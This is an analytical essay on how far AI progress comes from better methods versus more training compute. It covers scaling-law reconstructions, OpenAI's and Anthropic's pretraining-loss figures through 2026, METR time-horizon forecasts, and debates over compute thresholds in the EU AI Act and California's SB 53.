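Finally, the data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. The compute figures cover pretraining and sometimes fine-tuning, but not the long reasoning that made those models better. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten models, compute remained the largest influence at the frontier, but its share fell. The result is good evidence that larger pretraining runs drove much of the frontier's progress up to GPT-4.5, but it provides little evidence about progress since then, when developers have relied more on reinforcement learning and inference compute.

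### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small Transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or how the network represents word order. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave only the 7.9-fold gain described earlier.

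They then considered improvements they had not tested. Published estimates suggest gains of about 2-fold from networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives 76, which is still 290 times too small.

The missing gain could come from improvements whose effect depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to its reducible loss.

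| Design | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The newer components hardly change the exponent, so their gain stays roughly constant as compute grows. The LSTM's loss, however, falls more slowly than the Transformer's. When a Transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match the drop in loss. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute.

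The other scale-dependent improvement is the 2022 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, which splits it nearly evenly and replaced the 2020 rule. The two rules give similar results at small scale, but the results diverge as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3.7-fold gain for a typical notable model of 2023, and Ho and colleagues had earlier calculated a 2- to 4-fold gain for frontier models. Neither number comes from an experiment at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues also assumed that developers had followed the 2020 rule, and they used the original Chinchilla constants, which Epoch AI later corrected.

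At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget assigned to 2023, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold estimate, and the remaining gap could come from better data or from improvements the reconstruction omits.

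The weak point is the extrapolation, which spans five powers of ten because the LSTM runs, according to Epoch AI, used less than 10^17 FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain across the tested range. The experiments support the claim that the Transformer was the main improvement in network design better than they support any particular total. They cannot show that it mattered more than better data, which the reconstruction leaves out.

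### How the baseline changes the rate

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted can illustrate how much the choice of baseline matters. For a developer who keeps training the same modern Transformer with more and more compute, they give roughly these gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the same Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 90 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 540 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 3,200 | 1 |

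The developer's methods seem to have improved 36-fold relative to an LSTM, but they have not improved at all over the developer's own first model.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, uses this point to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. The objection is sound if the halving time is meant to measure how quickly researchers make new discoveries. But the savings are real, since a developer who still used LSTMs would need far more compute to get the same result. The halving time is also a poor guide to the future, because if compute stopped growing, the part of the gain that comes from scaling up an old invention would stop growing too.

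The essay also warns against counting the same improvement twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use falls from 60% to 40% because of problems exchanging data between them. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. If we count this as a 1.5-fold gain in methods and also count all the new chips as extra compute, we credit the engineers' work twice. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that better methods gave about a 4-fold gain a year. The essay suggests that his figure includes some gains of this kind, but presents no inside evidence.

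The essay's own test is nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that 6-fold cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold better use of the hardware, 5-fold better learning methods and 8-fold better data could together explain the drop. These four factors are guesses that happen to multiply to the measured total.

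### Faster estimates for recent models

In 2025, Ho and colleagues measured progress with the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where b represents the quality of a model's methods and k is the value of extra compute. To estimate k without mixing in better methods, they compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, and the average was 0.168. They then applied this value to other models and found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a given capability had therefore fallen by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

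Each family supplied only four models, and the estimates differ between families. The estimated gain is 4-fold a year using the slope from Llama 2 and 20-fold using the slope from Llama 3.1. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues used the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

We can also use these results to estimate how much of the progress came from better methods. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year at constant compute. Methods would then account for a little over half of the progress, though with the paper's range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, the share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%.

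Another analysis measured how quickly developers catch up with existing capabilities, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it found the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year according to the median line, and about 60-fold a year according to a weighted average of the lines.

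The lines are based on few models, and their slopes ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest started from Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute for its capability, so later models could match it with much less compute without any great advance in method. But models have also caught up quickly in other cases. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

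In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led both studies by Ho and colleagues, guessed that methods improve about 10-fold a year if post-training, meaning everything developers do after pretraining, is included. His 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold. He was openly unsure of the number and noted that it looks strange over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so at 10-fold a year the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks are not very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of this discrepancy, but is not convinced that they explain all of it.

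### Why the estimates disagree

The studies measure performance in different ways and hold different things fixed. The table gives their results as yearly gains, with 95% intervals in brackets unless otherwise noted.

| Study | What it measures | What it holds fixed | Gain from methods per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute needed to match AlexNet | The target score and the training images | 1.7-fold |
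| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy of published image models | One formula and a steady rate of progress | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 10) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of published language models | The value of scale, and one rate of progress for all developers | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores | The value of compute and each developer's advantage | About 3.5-fold, for shared progress only |
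| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss in small experiments, extrapolated | The training text and a list of known improvements | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across many benchmarks | The value of compute within Llama families | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Catch-up analysis, 2025 | Lowest compute at each level of a benchmark index | The benchmark level | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| Anson Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | Nothing, as it is a judgement | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

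The lower estimates for language models are mostly based on loss, and the higher ones on benchmarks, which are more sensitive to data aimed at particular tasks. Gundlach and colleagues used the same training text for every design, so their experiments exclude gains from better data. The experiment with old and new datasets found that those gains can be large on benchmarks. Some of the rise in benchmark scores may reflect training for the tests instead of wider ability, in which case the higher estimates overstate progress.

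The studies also cover different periods and kinds of training. The 2024 regression uses data through 2023 and covers only pretraining. Later studies include some models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, which raises their scores, but much of the compute used for it is missing from the data. Longer answers also raise scores, but training compute does not include the compute used to generate them. Both omissions increase the apparent contribution of better methods.

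Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier. A follower can learn from a competitor's published methods, train on its model's outputs (distillation) and know in advance that the goal is possible. The 16-fold to 60-fold estimate includes distilled models, while the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues tried to leave them out. Distilled models belong in the data when estimating how soon others can reproduce a capability, but they are much less relevant to how capable the next frontier model will be.

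These differences matter a great deal for compute's share. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve m-fold, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln m).

Compute's share is 62% with the 2.7-fold gain from the 2024 regression and 41% with Anson Ho's 10-fold estimate. Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold gives shares from 70% to 29%. The growth of compute is fairly well known, so nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the rate at which methods improve.

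The formula also attributes to methods gains that depend on scale. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the improvements were equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3,360 at the scale of 2023, but by only about 16 at about 10^15 FLOP. The smaller figure includes the published estimate for networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. On a logarithmic scale, a developer who had stayed at 10^15 FLOP would have received only about a third of the gain, because the rest required both the new methods and a larger budget.

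## What the laboratories' own loss figures show, 2022 to 2026

The estimates of compute's share depend on models whose developers published the details, and few leading laboratories still publish them. In November 2026 OpenAI released some of the missing evidence in a paper by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the losses of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning (RL). Pachocki wanted laboratories to use such figures to set shared safety limits. The figures also show when OpenAI's pretraining improved and when it did not, because they cover four years of its models, all measured on the same text.

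### Thirteen models on one test

The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists three of the losses, from which we can calculate the perplexities.

| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
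| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

Pachocki did not name the third model (Aubard, 2026, *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*), but he credited it with groundbreaking results in mathematics. It gives the typical real token about 16% more probability than GPT-4 does. These losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.97, but the two tests are not comparable because computer code is more predictable than most prose.

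Progress between these models was very uneven. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss started to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend make the later fall four to ten times as fast, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

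The earlier line averages a sharp drop and a long plateau. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.08 in three and a half years, about as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The bend also depends on which models are included. Because GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, a line through only the best model at each date would start falling a year earlier and bend less sharply.

OpenAI's methods may have improved even while its loss stayed flat. If methods improved 2.7-fold a year, as the 2024 regression on language models estimated, a developer could have matched GPT-4's loss by the end of 2025 with about a fifteenth of its compute. OpenAI may have used better methods to make its models cheaper to train and run, while putting more of its effort into RL. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the series as proof that pretraining never stalled. That is right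 for 2026, but the chart fits the claim for earlier years only if the gains went into cheaper models.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pachocki argues that most other methods in AI harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. Two models from OpenAI's plateau, GPT-4o and o3, show how much that harnessing can add. They have roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Epoch AI's table for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lists 129 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and 147 for o3. The gap is 18 to 22 points. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without long reasoning, such a gain would have taken at least three years, but the two models came out less than a year apart.

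Lorica credits much of the gain to RL. The comparison cannot separate the effect of RL from the effects of the longer answers that RL made useful or of better data in the later stages of training. It does establish that a base model's loss reflects none of these effects. OpenAI measures that loss before RL begins, and writing out a chain of reasoning before an answer does not change it.

The missed gains still required compute, for o3's heavier RL and for its longer answers. So the pair is strong evidence that progress doesn't come from pretraining alone, but much weaker evidence against the importance of scale in a broader sense.

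Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post from November 2026, measured the same kind of gain across 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. They ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula of this kind:

ECI = a × log-perplexity + b × release date + constant

Capability among models with the same loss rose by 6.9 points a year (the value of b), with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so gains that did not appear in the loss were equivalent to about 52% of that pace.

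This is a better guide to the typical case than GPT-4o and o3, which are an extreme example. But b includes everything other than loss that changed over time, such as training aimed at the benchmarks and distillation from stronger models. The other half of the improvement accompanied lower loss, which could have come from larger runs, better algorithms or better data. Ivanov also doubts how far the result applies to closed frontier models.

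### Is the fall in 2026 real?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of the measurement. Newer models train on more code, so they may have improved faster on code than on other text. Their training data probably also includes more recent code, with the libraries and coding habits that OpenAI's engineers now use. OpenAI's models may also have written part of the test sample, which might make it especially easy for their successors to predict.

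Ivanov's data partly resolve this. He measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixed collection, all written after the models' training cutoffs. Results on the three correlated strongly, and the 52% figure changed little whichever he used. At least among open-weight models, then, a low loss on code usually goes with a low loss on other text. This makes an effect confined to code less likely, but Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models or use its private code.

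Mowshowitz raises a problem with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a total loss of 910, or 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the passage into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 910/950, or 0.96 per token. Without a correction, such a change would make the later models look worse than they are. It might have hidden some progress in 2024, but it cannot explain a fall that began in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

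OpenAI also admits that its sample of held-out code is small. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them, and comparisons between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. But a small sample is less likely to represent the code it was drawn from, let alone everything else a model has to predict.

Anthropic's loss figures provide a partial check. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the 2020 experiments on scaling laws, published them on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to Pachocki's post. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

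The two companies used different test texts, so the curves cannot show whose models predict better. But a flaw found only in OpenAI's code sample would not have affected Anthropic's curve. Mowshowitz doubts that the fall is an artefact, and the evidence tends to support him, although the sevenfold figure could easily be too high.

### Faster pretraining, steady benchmark scores

According to Techkoll, METR found no break in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI) at the time of the apparent 2026 speed-up in pretraining, although faster pretraining progress might be expected to make benchmark scores rise faster too. The ECI did speed up in 2024, by 90% according to Epoch AI, but OpenAI's loss was flat at the time.

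METR proposed an explanation in a research note of December 5. Models differ in their base loss and in how well they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length. Using tokens better can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use tokens freely. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes receive less review than its research reports.

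The hypothesis fits 2024 and 2025 well. GPT-4o and o3 are the kind of pair it predicts, and Techkoll reports a similar observation from Kaplan, who wrote that large-scale RL had raised capability a great deal and hardly changed loss. For 2026, the hypothesis also requires gains from other sources to have shrunk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ECI rises by 14 points a year, with 1 point from better pretraining and 13 from everything else. If pretraining's contribution grows to 7 points, the total stays at 14 only if the contribution from everything else falls to 7.

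Such a drop is plausible, since faster pretraining could have hidden the slowdown in gains from RL that some forecasters expected for 2026 or 2027. The data may also cover too short a period to reveal a change. In this example, 6 extra points a year would add only 4.5 points in nine months, and a single ECI score is uncertain by two or three points. A developer's fall in loss on code may also raise benchmark scores less than it appears to. Until there are more models, the steady indices are a reason not to treat the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold speed-up in capability.

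### Possible causes of the fall

OpenAI may have trained larger models after a delay. GPT-4.5 supports this explanation, because it was larger than OpenAI's other models from the plateau and had a clearly lower loss. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI could raise benchmark scores cheaply with RL, so it needed a larger base model less. Once it returned to bigger runs, the loss would have fallen within a few months to reflect several years of growth in compute.

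Research may have accumulated in the same way. A laboratory can improve its data, optimiser and network design every month, but its base models' loss changes only when it trains a new one. If several releases share a base model, or if OpenAI waited to combine many changes in a new run, two or three years of steady work would look like a sudden advance. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher, writing as Tenobrus, who says that greater compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the speed-up in AI research. That supports an explanation based on methods, but the remark is brief, concerns the industry, and includes no figures for these 13 models.

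AI systems may have helped to find the improvements, since by 2026 they were doing far more of the laboratories' programming than before. The timing counts somewhat against this, because OpenAI must have planned and at least partly trained the first of the improved models in 2025, when the available agents were weaker. Pachocki places the largest effect in the future, writing that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements", similar to the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027.

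The histories of individual companies are another reason for caution about inferring AI help from a bend in the trend. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024), pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's ECI trends each bent only once, when progress roughly doubled in speed, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, because agents were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may have come from large-scale RL, as OpenAI's did, only later. This is a good objection, but it concerns capability scores, and RL cannot explain a fall in base-model loss.

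Google DeepMind has reported on its own progress, but without a loss series. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the company had seen no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and when its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment.

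This supports the view that a model can beat the trend because its developer spent more on it. But Google DeepMind did not say how much compute and organisation each contributed, and its statements are not entirely consistent. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published by The News International on November 29.

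### The missing compute figures

Raschka asked for a version of OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If larger runs caused the fall in loss, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and the 2026 models should lie close to one smooth curve. If methods or data improved, the newer models should lie below the older models' curve, with a lower loss at the same compute. OpenAI has not published the compute for these models, so outsiders cannot draw that chart.

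A rough calculation shows how much is unknown. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.18 when the developer divides compute well. If the same exponent applied to OpenAI's code and the floor were E, going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 by scale alone would multiply compute by

((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.18).

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the value of E, the irreducible loss. Pachocki expects models to reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, so he presumably thinks E is lower than that.

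| Assumed floor | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times |
| 0.4 | 7 times |
| 0.6 | 39 times |
| 0.65 | 120 times |

The published losses are compatible with scale explaining all of the improvement since GPT-4 or only part of it. If OpenAI's pretraining compute grew fivefold a year, a run in November 2026 would have about 370 times GPT-4's compute, which is more than enough in every row of the table. Scale alone could then have produced the whole improvement, provided the exponent carries over. But if the model at 0.76 used only twice GPT-4's compute and the floor is 0.6, scale would explain about a quarter of the fall in loss.

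The compute figures Raschka requested would not by themselves show why a new model fell below the old curve. The cause could be a better algorithm or cleaner data, and the chart would look the same whether people or AI systems had found the improvement. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to retrain its older recipes with more compute and its newer ones on older data. It would also have to record which ideas came from its models. Pachocki wrote that publishing even the losses took some consideration, because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

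## Compute and loss as stand-ins for capability in forecasts and rules

Forecasters cannot test models that nobody has built, and regulators have to decide which models to supervise before they know what those models can do. Both groups have used training compute as a stand-in for capability because developers know it before training starts. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a similar role for pretraining loss. A stand-in is useful only while it keeps roughly the same relation to capability. If models improve faster than their compute grows, forecasts based on compute underestimate progress, and thresholds set in FLOP miss models that lawmakers meant to cover.

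### A forecast built on compute

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to the time horizon if compute grew more slowly. They started from

Y = F(A × C).

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, so A × C is effective compute. Nobody knows the function F, but if it is a power law with exponent γ, then

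growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. The Llama and Qwen families gave a γ of about 0.45, so ten times the compute with the same methods makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

Methods depend on compute too, through experiments, and in the paper's model they end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If experiments and training keep the same shares of a developer's total, the formula becomes

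growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute.

Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

To project future compute, the researchers used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate. On those projections, compute growth slows from about 2028.

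| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months afterward. A milestone two doublings past that point arrives 14 months late, and one eight doublings past it arrives 56 months late. The delays would also be longer if each tenfold increase in compute produced a smaller gain than the one before, as the flattening among the largest Llama models may suggest. Under that assumption, the one-week milestone arrives seven years late instead of two.

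The result depends on the assumption that only compute limits research, so that extra researchers, human or artificial, add nothing. This assumption rules out what the paper calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tried a version that includes human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

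That is reassuring only if research labour keeps growing at a human pace. If AI systems increased research labour tenfold a year while compute grew fivefold, the same formula would give a slowdown of about 30%.

### What METR found in 2026

METR's November 2026 report on AI capabilities relevant to AI research put the doubling time for time horizons at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have given about seven hours. At the newer pace, models would reach a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) in the autumn of 2027, two years before the paper's trend line and six years before its slowdown forecast. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but that change is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

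These measurements test the assumption of a fixed ratio between the growth of compute and the growth of the time horizon. A doubling time of 3.6 months means the time horizon grows tenfold a year. With the paper's ratio, which was close to one, OpenAI's total compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year, but the training compute of frontier models has grown only about fivefold a year. The measurements don't test what happens when compute growth slows, because the projected slowdown is still more than a year away.

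The ratio has probably changed. If the cause was a one-time gain from reasoning models and reinforcement learning (RL), the ratio may fall back, and a compute slowdown would then delay progress much as the paper predicts. If AI systems are now doing enough of the research to speed it up, the paper's main assumption no longer holds. The forecast's dates are already too late to rely on, but its warning that slower compute growth would delay progress is still valid.

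### How long compute can keep growing

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's compute. If the compute used in the largest run grew fivefold each year from July 2025, it would reach that level in the spring of 2029.

Electric power was the tightest limit in that estimate. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP lasting 100 days would need 58 million of these chips and 81 gigawatts, about a sixth of average electricity use in the United States. The run is feasible only with much more efficient chips and more time. In a 2025 forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI expected the largest runs of 2030 to use 4 to 16 gigawatts.

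Chip supply allowed somewhat larger runs, of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, though this estimate was very uncertain. The main bottlenecks were memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors.

Growth could slow well before it meets these ceilings. Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that larger computing projects take longer to plan and build, so each multiplication of compute will take more time than the last. OpenAI's projections show growth slowing from 2028, which fits that view. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. They think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research.

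The largest training runs also appear to be growing more slowly already. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that this was far below outside estimates and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's next large run, due to start in January 2027, would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If that is right and nobody else trains a larger model, the largest run would have grown only threefold in the year and a half since Grok 4.

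This evidence is thin and concerns single runs. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues instead depends on total compute, most of which goes to experiments and may still be growing quickly.

### Would software progress continue at fixed compute?

If compute stopped growing, progress would depend on better methods. Forecasts based on past rates of software progress would then be too optimistic, because part of the value of scale-dependent improvements came from the growth of training runs.

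The dispute matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI methods set off ever faster progress on a fixed stock of chips. Many models of this process depend on one number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

The variable r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next come faster. If it is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than additional AI researchers can make up for, and progress tapers off. Improvements that depend on scale inflate the measured efficiency gains, so estimates of r from historical data are too high.

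Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection but argues that the correction is probably small. Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, guesses that AI companies compare new methods with recent ones, not with those of a decade ago. In an example with made-up numbers, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

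| Scale of the comparison | Compute used with 2026 methods | Compute needed with 2025 methods | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 scale, as companies probably measure it | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3-fold |
| 2025 scale, as if compute had not grown | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5-fold |

The correction stays small because the benefits of older inventions cancel out. If a company used the Transformer in both years, the Transformer's benefits are on both sides of the comparison, however much they grew with scale. Only the year's new inventions get a boost from the extra compute, and only from one year's worth of it. If companies make the comparison every few months, the boost is even smaller.

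But even the correction in this example could determine whether an explosion is possible. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold is about three-quarters of 3.3-fold, so r falls by about a quarter. An r of 1.5 would fall to 1.14 and still allow an explosion, while an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and rule it out. The reply also applies only to rates that companies measure in this way, and not to estimates with a distant baseline, such as the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, most of which may depend on scale.

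On the other hand, testing scaled-down versions of the 2026 methods may understate what engineers could have found if compute had stayed at 10^25 FLOP. They design those methods for 2026 budgets, and would otherwise have looked for methods that worked well at the smaller size. Companies could settle much of this by publishing real numbers for both rows of the table, as Davidson asks.

### Thresholds in law

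The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities or impact.

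These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and companies had a year to comply, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). By then the threshold was in doubt. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. An internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold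 a looming test* (2026) called the number outdated.

No fixed threshold can serve every purpose people have for this one. It has to rise as training runs grow if it is meant to cover only the few largest models, but fall as methods improve if it is meant to cover every model above some level of capability. If methods become 2.7 times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes about 5 × 10^23 in 2026, and at tenfold a year it takes 10^22. The problem was already visible in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. By the usual rule, pretraining its base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold, while the older and weaker GPT-4 was over it.

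Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and techniques such as distillation and longer reasoning raise capability while adding little or nothing to training compute. Training compute is also hard to count when a model goes through several stages of training, perhaps at different companies. Hooker preferred thresholds that adjust as models change, combined with other measures of risk.

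Heim and Koessler defended a narrower use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A regulator can know a model's compute before training begins, at little cost, and can check it against records of chips and electricity. No benchmark has these advantages. They proposed that regulators use compute to select models for closer examination, and then use tests of each model to decide what its developer must do.

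This answers much of Hooker's criticism, since false alarms are acceptable in a first filter. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious failure, and the evidence on that risk has shifted. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and RL. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it, although a single larger model could still bring Anthropic under the law. The European threshold is lower and covers more models, but the margin by which they exceed it shrinks each year.

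The same disclosure worries people who hope to enforce international agreements by monitoring large computing clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal to make improvements in AI methods public on the assumption that every cluster large enough to exploit them is monitored. If training frontier models takes less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller and less visible clusters may soon be enough.

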